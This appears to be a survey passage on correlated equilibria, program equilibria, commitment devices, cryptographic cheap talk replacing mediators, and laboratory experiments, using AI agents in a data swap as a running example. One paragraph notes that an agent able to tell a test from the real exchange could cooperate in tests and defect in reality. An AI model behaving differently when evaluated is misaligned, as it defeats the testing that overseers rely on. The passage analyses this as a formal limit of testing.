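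The programs also need not all work in the same way. In a trust game from Cooper and colleagues, player 1 can keep \$3, or send it to player 2, who then has \$6. A fair player 2 returns \$4, and a greedy one returns nothing. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the result is "fair". If player 2's program is greedy with probability $g$, player 2 expects $(1-g)(2+4g)$. This rises from 2 at $g = 0$ to 2.25 at $g = 1/4$, so some greed pays. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 expects

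$$(1-g)^2(2+4g) = 2 - 6g^2 + 4g^3$$

This is never above 2, so player 2 does best to submit a program that is always fair.

### Programs that search for proofs

A program could also try to *prove* how the other program will behave. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied such programs in 2014, and Critch, Dennis and Russell developed versions with limited resources in 2022. In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program looks for a proof of at most $k$ symbols that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Duclaux and colleagues call this program DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

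Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if $k$ is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to avoid an endless regress of proofs about proofs. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If $P$ has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so $P$ is true. The proof system can establish this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. Since the programs accept only proofs up to a certain length, the full argument uses a version of the theorem for bounded proofs, which is why $k$ must be large enough.

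As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It therefore also can't be exploited, and two copies form a program equilibrium. Unlike programs that require an exact match, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own.

However, some programs that look cooperative fail to reach mutual cooperation. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

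Proof search may be impractical for large neural networks because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about their output. Simulating a network only requires running it.

### Programs with shared parameters

Neural networks depend on many continuous numerical parameters, and small changes to these usually change the behaviour gradually. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with such parameters. In their simplest model, each of two players chooses a number $\theta_i$ between $-B$ and $B$, and player $i$ cooperates with probability

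$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + \gamma\theta_{-i})}}$$

The coupling $\gamma$ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the other player's parameter. If $\gamma = 0$, they are playing the ordinary game.

Todorov and colleagues consider players who start near $\theta = (0, 0)$ and repeatedly adjust their own parameter in the direction that raises their own payoff. Let mutual cooperation pay $R$, mutual defection $P$, defecting against a cooperator $T$ and cooperating against a defector $S$. If $R + T - P - S$ is positive, the players move towards cooperation when $\gamma$ exceeds

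$$\gamma^* = \frac{T + P - R - S}{R + T - P - S}$$

For the data swap, $\gamma^* = 2/4 = 1/2$. Near the starting point, a player who raises their parameter cooperates more, which lowers their payoff by 1 per unit. The other player's cooperation rises by $\gamma$ times as much, and each unit of it adds 2 to the first player's payoff. Raising the parameter is therefore worthwhile if $2\gamma > 1$.

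Passing this threshold doesn't guarantee a cooperative equilibrium. If $\gamma = 0.6$, $B = 5$ and both players choose 5, each cooperates almost always and gets about 2. But a player who switches to −5 cooperates with probability 0.12, while the other still cooperates with probability 0.88, so the switch raises the player's payoff to 2.64. Todorov and colleagues therefore test separately whether a player could gain by moving away from the boundary. With $\gamma = 1$, both players always have the same probability of cooperating, and choosing the highest parameter is best.

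The model takes $\gamma$ as given, and its results depend heavily on this assumption. A player can choose any parameter but cannot stop their own behaviour from responding to the other player's, whereas players in the game with a mediator can always act alone.

### Private information

Commitment devices can also help players who have private information. Kalai and colleagues give an example with a treasure in one of three places. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot talk, and they need to meet at the treasure to dig it up. Without devices, they can succeed at most two times out of three.

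Suppose each player can instead choose a "stubborn" or a "flexible" device. A stubborn device sends its owner home. A flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses "stubborn" exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it, because their choice of device conveys what they know.

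*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) characterises the payoffs players can achieve if they choose their devices after learning their private information. These payoffs must be feasible, incentive compatible and *interim* individually rational. Incentive compatibility means that no player gains by acting as though they had different information. *Interim* individual rationality means that, for each player, the others have a punishment that leaves that player no better off than the plan does, whatever the player's private information is.

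Unlike communication equilibrium, this does not require players to want to obey advice once they hear it, because their devices bind them. In the earlier example with clean or faulty data, player 2's device could commit to using the data fully if player 1's device indicates that the data are clean, and with checks if it indicates that they are faulty. An owner of clean data gets 3 by being honest, an owner of faulty data gets 2, and either gets 1 by lying. Each player's average payoff is 2.5, compared with 2 for player 1 and 2.25 for player 2 under the noisy advice. Advice alone couldn't achieve this, since player 2 would discard any data the mediator revealed to be faulty.

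Requiring honesty can still leave players worse off. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes this requirement for players who can prove what they know. In its example, two countries dispute territory, and country 1 offers a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, a strong country 2 ends up fighting a war that both would prefer to avoid. The ability to admit inspectors does not help on its own, because country 2 is worse off if country 1 learns of the weak point.

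With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, country 2 can admit inspectors on condition that country 1 has committed to an acceptable division and to leaving the weak point alone. More generally, each player's device discloses that player's private information only to players with the right devices. If one player deviates, the others still share their information with each other but not with the deviator, and they use it to choose the punishment. This can sustain every feasible payoff that is interim individually rational, whether or not it is incentive compatible.

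In some games, these devices therefore achieve more than a mediator that has to rely on unverified reports. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that honesty and full efficiency can be incompatible when a buyer and a seller bargain and each knows only their own valuation. A mediator that could verify the reports would not have this problem.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that implement the devices through simulation, so that players don't need identical code. The programs use a shared random signal to stop their simulations at the same depth. This makes them slightly exploitable, because they sometimes disclose and cooperate unconditionally. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, a deviator can gain at most

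$$\delta = u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)$$

which is about 2% of $u$ when $\varepsilon = 1\%$.

A more basic difficulty is that a program's code may contain the private information, so showing the code reveals it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. Although they argue that the box is not a mediator because it makes no strategic decisions, the players would still have to trust it to keep their secrets.

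### Seeing only part of a program

The companies in the data swap won't show each other their code, although each might learn something about the other's agent by testing it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the other program's text. If the distribution always identifies the right program, the model is Tennenholtz's game. If the distribution never changes, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

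Uncertainty about the opponent's program makes even careful programs exploitable. Suppose a program cooperates when it is at least 70% sure that the opponent's program is one it can prove would cooperate with it. If 80% of the programs that look like the opponent's are cooperative, it cooperates. A company whose program is among the other 20% can then defect and get a payoff of 3.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if they can replace any program they might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player chooses. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which each player chooses a program without randomizing are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. To see why other outcomes are ruled out, suppose an outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, so some player would gain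 by changing their action. That player can submit a program that makes the change but looks the same as before, so the opponent's program responds as before and the player gains. In the data swap, mutual defection is the only outcome of such an equilibrium.

This limits what the companies can learn from tests. If an agent can tell a test from the real exchange, its owner can make it cooperate in every test and defect in the real exchange. Extra information helps only if it reveals something about what the agent will do in the real exchange. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows more outcomes, since it also changes the inputs the programs respond to.

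A mediator does not need to know anything about the agents' code. Its threats depend only on who has delegated, and a company cannot secretly withdraw its agent while the mediator is choosing the agent's action. Both companies can therefore keep their code private and still exchange their data, as long as they trust the mediator to follow its rule.

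## Theorems on doing without a trusted mediator

Players who can talk before the game might be able to replace a mediator who recommends actions, by randomly drawing a joint action so that each learns only their own part. Game theorists call this *cheap talk*, because the messages are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. Whether it can replace the mediator depends on how many players there are, how much they can compute and how many of them might collude.

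### Two players who only talk

If two fully rational players have no private information about the game, talking lets them reach only mixtures of Nash equilibria, a known result that Gerardi and Myerson (2005) summarise in *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication*. The drivers in Chicken therefore can't use talking to get the 5.25 each that private advice achieves.

To see why, suppose the players start with independent private coin tosses $r_1$ and $r_2$. Each message depends only on the sender's own tosses and on the messages so far. The probability of a whole conversation $m$, given the tosses, is therefore a product $f_m(r_1)\,g_m(r_2)$, and

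$$P(r_1, r_2 \mid m) \;\propto\; P(r_1)\,f_m(r_1) \cdot P(r_2)\,g_m(r_2)$$

The tosses are still independent once both players know $m$, and so are the actions based on them. In equilibrium these actions are also best replies to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The conversation can only select which Nash equilibrium the players play.

Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, prove that two players with private information can reach essentially every communication equilibrium by talking to each other, provided that a device gives them correlated private signals before they talk. The device doesn't need to receive any of their information.

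### Four or more players

Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, found a way for people to deal cards fairly over the telephone. Bárány then proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that, without a mediator, four or more players can draw a joint action from a given distribution so that each learns only their own part. His method works only when the probabilities are rational. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) proposes a method for irrational probabilities that also takes finitely many rounds.

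*Universal Mechanisms* (Forges 1990) extends the approach to players with private information. It constructs a single scheme of plain conversation that works for every such game with at least four players. Together with Bárány's result, this scheme lets the players do without a mediator that collects their reports.

Not all four need a stake in the game. For example, two drivers can use two bystanders to hide information from each other without having to trust either bystander alone.

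Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, shows roughly how this is possible. To hide a number, a player draws a random straight line whose height at 0 is that number, and gives player $j$ the height at $j$. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so one point reveals nothing about the number. Any two points reveal the line. Every player shares a random number this way and adds up the points they receive. These sums lie on a new line whose height at 0 is the total of the random numbers. Nobody knows this total, and it is uniformly random if at least one player drew honestly. The players use it to select an entry from the list of joint actions. Through further exchanges, they compute points that encode each player's recommendation and send those points only to that player.

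A player might send a false point. If a recipient has four points and one is false, the recipient can identify it because the other three lie on a line. With only three points, the recipient can't tell which is false, because any two of them define a line. Hiding a number from groups of $k$ players requires replacing the line with a curve that takes $k+1$ points to determine. Correcting $k$ false points takes another $2k$ points, so the method needs $3k+1$ players.

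### Two players with encryption

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), showed that two players can do without helpers if their computing power is limited. For the device that gives each driver 5.25 in Chicken, they start from a public list of four pairs, with player 1's action first: (yield, yield), (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield). The first pair appears twice because it has probability 1/2. The drivers then proceed as follows:

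1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts all eight actions separately with a key that only player 1 can undo, and sends the result to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks one of the four pairs at random. Player 2 re-encrypts player 1's half of it, so that player 1 won't recognise it, and sends it back. Some encryption schemes allow this without knowledge of the contents.
3. Player 1 decrypts this half and learns their own recommendation, but not which pair it came from.
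4. Player 1 reveals player 2's half of all four pairs, together with the random numbers used to encrypt them. Player 2 repeats the encryption to check them, and reads the half that belongs to the chosen pair.

Player 2 has now seen three yields and one dare in shuffled order. If the chosen half is a "yield", player 1's "dare" is equally likely to be paired with any of the three yields. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to dare with probability 1/3, as with a mediator.

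Either player could cheat, for example by encrypting a different list. Player 1 therefore has to prove that the encrypted list is a shuffle of the agreed one, and player 2 has to prove that the returned item comes from the encrypted list. They can do this with cryptographic proofs that don't reveal the shuffle or the choice. Dodis and colleagues fit the whole exchange into five messages.

The protocol avoids the limit on two-player talk because the conversation contains player 1's advice in a form that player 2 can't read in any feasible amount of time. A player with unlimited computing power could decrypt the list, and the argument for mixtures of Nash equilibria would apply again. Dodis and colleagues therefore assume that both players can run only efficient algorithms and ignore negligible gains, such as those from guessing a key. They call an equilibrium under these assumptions a computational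 Nash equilibrium. If secure two-party computation is possible, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game there is a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

Some cryptographic assumption is unavoidable here. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, studies a version of Chicken in which two drivers get 15 each if both yield and nothing if they crash. If only one yields, that driver gets 6 and the other gets 21. The best symmetric advice gives each driver 14. Any protocol that achieves this without a mediator could be turned into *oblivious transfer*, in which a bit gets through with probability 1/2 and the sender doesn't learn whether it did. Oblivious transfer is enough to build secure two-party computation in general.

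Player 1 learns their recommendation first and could quit before step 4. Cryptographers usually find this hard to prevent, but here the players still have to play the game afterwards. If player 1 quits, player 2 plays a strategy that limits player 1's expected payoff to the threat point. Player 1 then never gains by quitting, because obeying a recommendation is a best reply to some mixture of player 2's actions, and a best reply to any mixture gives at least the threat point. In Chicken, a player 1 who is told to yield expects 14/3 from continuing and at most 2 from quitting.

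### Threats that nobody would carry out

Punishing player 1 for quitting may also hurt player 2, and no mediator is there to carry out the punishment, so player 1 might quit expecting player 2 not to go through with it. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge this objection. It doesn't apply to Chicken, because after player 1 quits, the players can settle on the Nash equilibrium where player 2 dares and player 1 yields, and neither gains by changing their move alone.

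Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring best replies at every point of the game, but this doesn't suit players who rely on encryption. For any particular encrypted message, there is a short program that already contains the decrypted text, so no efficient strategy is best at every point. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010), propose a weaker condition, the *threat-free* Nash equilibrium. Roughly, it excludes a threat only if the threatened player would gain by ignoring it and both then played sensibly. Failing to break a code doesn't threaten anyone, so the condition allows it.

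They also give a protocol that meets this condition:

1. Player 1 commits to a random string by sending it in sealed form.
2. Player 2 answers with another random string.
3. Player 1 opens the first string, and the two together select a Nash equilibrium from a list.

If either player quits, both play the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the quitter, so the punishment is credible. However, the protocol covers only those mixtures of Nash equilibria for which no other such mixture is better for both players. This excludes the device that gives each player an expected payoff of 5.25 in Chicken.

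Hubáček and colleagues determine which other correlated equilibria two players can reach without empty threats. The condition is that every recommendation must give the player who hears it at least as much, on average, as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The 5.25 device easily meets this condition, because its recommendations are worth 14/3 or 7 and each driver's worst Nash equilibrium gives 2. In some games, however, the payoffs of an attractive correlated equilibrium do not meet it. In their examples, the only Nash equilibrium gives a player less than the correlated equilibrium does on average, but more than the player can expect after hearing one particular recommendation, so a player who hears that recommendation would rather break off.

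Giving both players their recommendations at the same moment, or giving the dissatisfied player theirs last, doesn't help, because that player can still send the other a complete record of what they saw during the protocol. Once the other player knows the dissatisfied player's recommendation, the correlation is useless and the two are back to playing Nash equilibria. If a mediator speaks to each player in private, a player can claim to have heard something but has no record to prove it.

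### Coalitions and faulty players

So far only one player at a time has deviated. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern extended the theory in 2006 to equilibria that are *$(k,t)$-robust*. Roughly, no group of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating together, and no group of up to $t$ others can harm anyone else. The second group may be malicious, faulty or simply have payoffs that nobody knows. (Here $t$ is a number of players and has nothing to do with threat points.)

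*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives conditions on the number of players $n$ under which talk among the players can replace the mediator. The last two columns show the smallest $n$ in two simple cases.

| Condition | What else the players need | Result | $k=1$, $t=0$ | $k=1$, $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k+3t$ | Nothing | Exact, in a bounded number of rounds | 4 | 7 |
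| $n > 2k+3t$ | Known payoffs and a punishment | Exact, but with no fixed limit on rounds | 3 | 6 |
| $n > 2k+2t$ | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximate | 3 | 5 |
| $n > k+3t$ | Cryptography | Approximate | 2 | 5 |
| $n > k+t$ | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 2 | 3 |

"Approximate" means a player might still gain a small amount $\varepsilon$ by deviating. A punishment is a plan that leaves deviators worse off than the equilibrium does, even if up to $k+t$ players don't join in. A public-key infrastructure lets everyone verify which key belongs to whom.

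The first row includes the results of Bárány and Forges as the case $k=1$, $t=0$. Abraham and colleagues point out that cryptographers had essentially proved the whole row in 1988, without considering payoffs.

Abraham and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds on $n$. When $n$ is too small, there is some equilibrium with a mediator that players cannot reproduce by talking among themselves, though they may still be able to do so in many games. Several of the proofs use the problem of Byzantine agreement, in which honest participants must reach the same decision even when faulty ones tell different people different things.

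No method with a fixed maximum number of rounds of conversation can replace the mediator in all three-player games, even with a punishment available. If everyone knows when the conversation must end, the threat of punishment no longer deters anyone after a certain point. An earlier proof by Elchanan Ben-Porath used a bounded conversation, so it could not be right for three players.

Applying the thresholds requires knowing which players act independently. On the internet, one person may hold several identities, and these count as a coalition. With 100 accounts and no faulty players, the threshold in the first row allows one person to control 33 accounts, but not 34. The players must also trust that nobody can intercept their messages, and in the last row they must trust the public-key infrastructure. Abraham and colleagues concede that doing without a mediator moves trust elsewhere, but argue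 that groups whose membership keeps changing may still find this easier than agreeing on an intermediary.

### Slow messages and sensible beliefs

These results assume that players talk in rounds and that every message arrives before the next round. On a real network, a player who hears nothing can't tell whether the sender is silent or the message is late. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that $n > 4k+4t$ players are enough to replace the mediator in this setting. With $n > 3k+3t$, they can still do so if they accept a small error.

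The secret-sharing example suggests why the extra players are needed. If $k$ players may never answer, a recipient must work with $n-k$ points. Up to $k$ of these may still be false, since the missing points may belong to honest players with slow connections. The recipient therefore needs $n - k \ge 3k+1$, or equivalently $n > 4k$. Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* that the bound $n > 4(k+t)$ is tight for exact results.

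Slow messages also mean that a conversation may never end, so the theory needs a rule for what the waiting players do. The game may impose a default action, or players may leave instructions in advance, like a will. If the payoffs are known and a punishment exists, a player can leave instructions to punish if an expected message never arrives. Abraham and colleagues show that $n > 3k+4t$ players are then enough.

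Geffner and Halpern return to empty threats in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), which also requires players to behave sensibly after unexpected messages. Groups of up to $k$ players still can't gain by deviating if $n > 3k$, or $n > 4k$ with slow messages. The proof gives the players "paranoid" beliefs. A group that receives messages that don't fit the plan concludes that the others have deviated only towards it and are still honest with each other. Its members therefore believe they cannot stop the rest from playing their part of the equilibrium, so they do best to play their own.

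For deviations by one player, this lowers the number of players required from the five in Dino Gerardi's 2004 result to four. In *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (2024), Laclau, Vida and Azacis also prove a four-player result for essentially every correlated equilibrium, using a similar requirement on beliefs.

### A mediator that only makes public announcements

Players who need a mediator may be able to use a much simpler one. Lehrer (1996) studied a mediator that receives private messages and responds only with public announcements, which it takes from a fixed table rather than choosing at random. This mediator can still generate every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, reduced the procedure to one message from each player and one announcement.

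They illustrate it with the distribution of the 5.25 device. Each driver secretly picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and sends it to the mediator, which announces A or B according to the table below. A driver who picked 1 or 2 yields on A and dares on B, and a driver who picked 3 or 4 does the reverse. The brackets show the resulting actions, player 1's first, with Y for yield and D for dare.

| | Player 2 picks 1 | Picks 2 | Picks 3 | Picks 4 |
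|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks 1** | A (Y, Y) | A (Y, Y) | A (Y, D) | B (D, Y) |
| **Picks 2** | A (Y, Y) | A (Y, Y) | B (D, Y) | A (Y, D) |
| **Picks 3** | A (D, Y) | B (Y, D) | B (Y, Y) | B (Y, Y) |
| **Picks 4** | B (Y, D) | A (D, Y) | B (Y, Y) | B (Y, Y) |

Every row and every column contains mutual yielding twice and each lone dare once. If one player picks at random, the other therefore can't change the probabilities by choosing a particular number. Each player also learns no more from the announcement than from private advice. If player 1 picked 1 and hears A, player 2 must have picked 1, 2 or 3, and will dare only with 3. Player 1 yields and expects player 2 to dare with probability 1/3. If player 1 hears B, player 2 must have picked 4 and will yield, so player 1 dares.

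The general construction expresses all the probabilities with a common denominator $d$, then fills the table so that each joint action takes up a share of every row and column equal to its probability. Some distributions need more than two announcements. For example, the mediator needs three if mutual yielding and the two lone dares each have probability 1/3.

Lehrer and Sorin extend the method to private information. The players also report what they know, and the mediator uses a different table for each combination of reports. This lets it generate every communication equilibrium whose probabilities are rational numbers. Lehrer and Sorin compare the mediator to an election, where private votes lead to a public result. Voters who act on both that result and their own vote are already coordinating to some degree.

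This mediator is easier to check than one that draws recommendations itself, because anyone who later learns the two numbers can look up what the announcement should have been. But the mediator must keep the numbers secret until everyone has moved, as it must with private advice. The method also protects only against deviations by a single player.

### What talk cannot replace

By the revelation principle, players can never achieve more by talking than they could with a mediator's private recommendations. Every equilibrium of the data swap with talk therefore ends in mutual defection, no matter how sophisticated the encryption is. In Chicken, the drivers still can't both yield every time.

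The punishments in these protocols don't change this. They deter a player from lying or quitting during the conversation, because the others can notice and respond before choosing their actions. But the players make their final moves at the same time, so a company that completes every step honestly and then keeps its data has already received the other company's data by the time anyone can react.

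Secure computation could also work out what a mediator would play for the companies that delegate, including how to punish a company that stays out. But each company would still receive the result only as advice. Holding a company to it when the company would rather back out requires something that controls the company's action, such as a program on a blockchain or in a protected part of a processor.

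## Laboratory experiments with people

In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best to follow the mediator's advice if the others do. To study whether real people expect others to follow it, economists have paid people to play games in which a computer acts as the mediator. In most of these experiments, the subjects know the payoffs, play many rounds with changing anonymous partners, and know that they may ignore the advice.

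### Good and bad advice in Chicken

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh, play a version of Chicken. Each driver gets 7 if both yield and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 9 and the other gets 3. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver dares with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4.

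Each subject played 20 rounds without advice and 20 rounds with advice from one of four devices. The experimenters told subjects the device's probabilities but never suggested that following the advice might benefit them.

| Device | Both dare | Each lone dare | Both yield | Obeyed "dare" | Obeyed "yield" | Average payoff | Payoff if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 74% | 73% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
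| **Coin toss** | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 57% | 78% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| **Bad** | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 48% | 63% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
| **Too good** | 0 | 1/10 | 4/5 | 51% | 61% | 5.35 | 6.80 |

The first three devices are correlated equilibria, but the fourth is not, because a driver told to yield would expect 6.56 from obeying and 8 from daring. A subject who ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium would still match "dare" advice 40% of the time and "yield" advice 60%, so only the good device and the coin toss clearly changed behaviour.

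The fourth device tests why people obey. It offers the highest payoffs if everyone follows it, so subjects who wanted to please the experimenters or maximise the joint payoff should have followed it most. But subjects obeyed "yield" about as often as chance would predict, and only 54% of the time in the last five rounds.

Subjects' behavior under the bad device is harder to explain, since obeying it is an equilibrium too. A driver told to yield is in the same position under the bad device as under the coin toss, knowing that the other driver was told to dare. Yet subjects obeyed the coin toss more often, 78% against 63%. They may have been responding to what the other drivers did. Yielding is the better choice if the other driver dares with probability above 40%. Drivers told to dare did so 57% of the time under the coin toss but only 48% of the time under the bad device, which left little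 reason to yield. Subjects also earned more by partly ignoring the bad device than they would have by obeying it.

Subjects earned little more with the good device (5.44 on average) than without any advice (5.39), because both members of a pair followed its advice only 53% of the time. Differences in earnings among the four devices were not statistically significant, though with four sessions per device the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

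### Doubts about the other player

Subjects may disobey a recommendation because they doubt that the other player will obey, or because they dislike how it would affect the two players' payoffs. Cason and Sharma (2007) separated these explanations in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 in a crash and 39 if both yield, while a lone darer gets 48 and the other player gets 9. Their device recommends each of the two lone-darer outcomes with probability 0.375 and mutual yielding with probability 0.25. If everyone obeys, each player expects 31.125, compared with 21 in the mixed equilibrium.

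This is the best symmetric device for the game, so a player told to yield expects 21 from either action. Even a small chance that the other player will ignore advice to dare makes daring the better choice. Subjects obeyed about 80% of the time and earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than they would have earned by always obeying.

Cason and Sharma then replaced the opponents with computer players that always obeyed, and told the subjects so. Subjects followed the advice more often, and the correlated equilibrium worked. But the change also meant that subjects had no human opponent whose earnings they might envy or care about, so in a further treatment another person received the computer player's earnings. Subjects still followed the advice, which suggests that those in the original experiment disobeyed because they doubted their opponents would obey.

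Explaining the device more fully doesn't remove the problem. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) tested 96 subjects in York, again with Chicken. A crash paid 2 each, mutual yielding paid 14 each, and a lone darer got 17 while the other driver got 11. One group was advised by a coin toss that decided who should dare, and the other by a device that recommended mutual yielding or one of the two lone dares, each with probability 1/3. Following either device yields 14 on average, compared with 13.25 in the mixed equilibrium. The instructions for the second device explained what each recommendation implied about the other player's, and that obeying is better on average if the other player obeys, but might not be otherwise.

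Subjects followed the coin toss's advice 78% of the time and the other device's advice 72% of the time. The difference was clearest when the advice was to yield, which they followed 88% of the time with the coin toss and 75% with the other device. With the coin toss, a player told to yield knows that the other player was told to dare, and so loses 9 points by disobeying if the other player obeys. With the other device, the average loss from disobeying is only 3 points.

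Despite these obedience rates, the subjects earned less than the mixed equilibrium predicts. They received an average of £7.82 with the coin toss and £7.50 with the other device, or about 13.0 and 12.5 points per round at 3 pence per point over 20 rounds. Every outcome except a crash gives the two players an average of 14 points, so they must have crashed in about 8% and 12.5% of rounds, compared with 6% in the mixed equilibrium. Bone and colleagues had no group without advice, so the advice may still have helped. But when a crash loses this many points, players must follow more than three-quarters of a mediator's advice to get the payoffs the theory predicts.

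Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Coordination via correlation*, found that subjects coordinated better when the device's messages named actions than when the messages had no direct connection to the actions. The subjects played a Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is better.

### Advice that favours one player

A fair coin toss gives both players the same expected payoff, but once it has landed, one of them stands to get less than the other. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied how much this inequality affects whether people follow recommendations, using 288 subjects in Istanbul. In their Battle of the Sexes, both players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks A gets more than the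 one who picks B. A computer recommended A to one player and B to the other at random, and subjects knew that the two recommendations always differed.

Each subject played one of six versions of the game, with nine rounds without advice, nine in which everyone received advice, and nine in which one member of each pair decided whether to ask for it. In the rounds where everyone received advice, subjects followed advice to play A 87–94% of the time, and the table shows how often they followed advice to play B. The "estimated payoff" column is calculated from these two rates, assuming that partners chose independently.

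| Higher and lower payoff | Obeyed "B" | Mixed Nash payoff | Estimated payoff | Payoff if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 4.1 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 4.6 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

Subjects followed the recommendation "B" less often when the gap between the payoffs widened and when the lower payoff shrank. Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by a dislike of unequal outcomes. Some subjects would rather both players get nothing than accept 1 while the other player gets 13.

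Money alone could explain part of the pattern. In the game with payoffs of 13 and 1, about 8% of players told to play A disobeyed, so a player told to play B earned 0.92 on average by obeying and 1.08 by disobeying. Disobeying also earned more in the game with payoffs of 10 and 1. However, when subjects in that game could choose whether to receive advice, 98% of the favoured players obeyed, so disadvantaged players clearly lost money by disobeying. Half of them disobeyed anyway, which is better evidence that people dislike inequality.

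When advice was optional, subjects asked for it 78% of the time, with no systematic difference between the games. They also followed advice more often in those rounds than in rounds where they had to receive it. But the optional rounds always came last, so experience may explain the difference.

Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed a mediator that withholds information and recommends actions to maximise group welfare when people are unsure how much they would benefit from each action. In an online experiment with 2,600 subjects, the recommendations did no better than giving everyone full information, because too few people followed them. Subjects followed them even less often when individual and group interests conflicted.

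### Correlated play without a device

In the rounds without advice, Duffy and Feltovich's subjects chose almost independently of each other. The two sides' choices were correlated at the 10% significance level in 6 of 64 blocks of rounds, about as many as chance would produce. But these subjects changed partners constantly, so they had little shared history to learn from.

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) had the same pairs play together for many rounds to test the learning theory of Hart and Mas-Colell. The subjects had no mediator and could not talk, and in the main treatments they did not know each other's payoffs. They saw either how much each of their actions had earned on average, or how much they would have earned by choosing differently.

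One of the games resembles rock-paper-scissors. Both players get 0 if they choose the same action, and otherwise one gets 200 and the other 100. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and average 100 each. If they avoided matching but remained otherwise unpredictable, they would average 150 each. This is a correlated equilibrium, and average play came close to it, even in treatments with more information.

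The results for Chicken support the theory less strongly. Each driver got 100 if both dared and 500 if both yielded. If only one dared, that driver got 600 and the other got 200. When subjects saw what their other action would have earned, average play was close to the Nash equilibria in which one driver dares and the other yields. These are also correlated equilibria, but they are less efficient than the one in which mutual yielding and each of the two outcomes with a single darer have probability 1/3. In other treatments, many pairs settled on mutual yielding. This isn't a correlated equilibrium of a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can sustain it by threatening to dare later.

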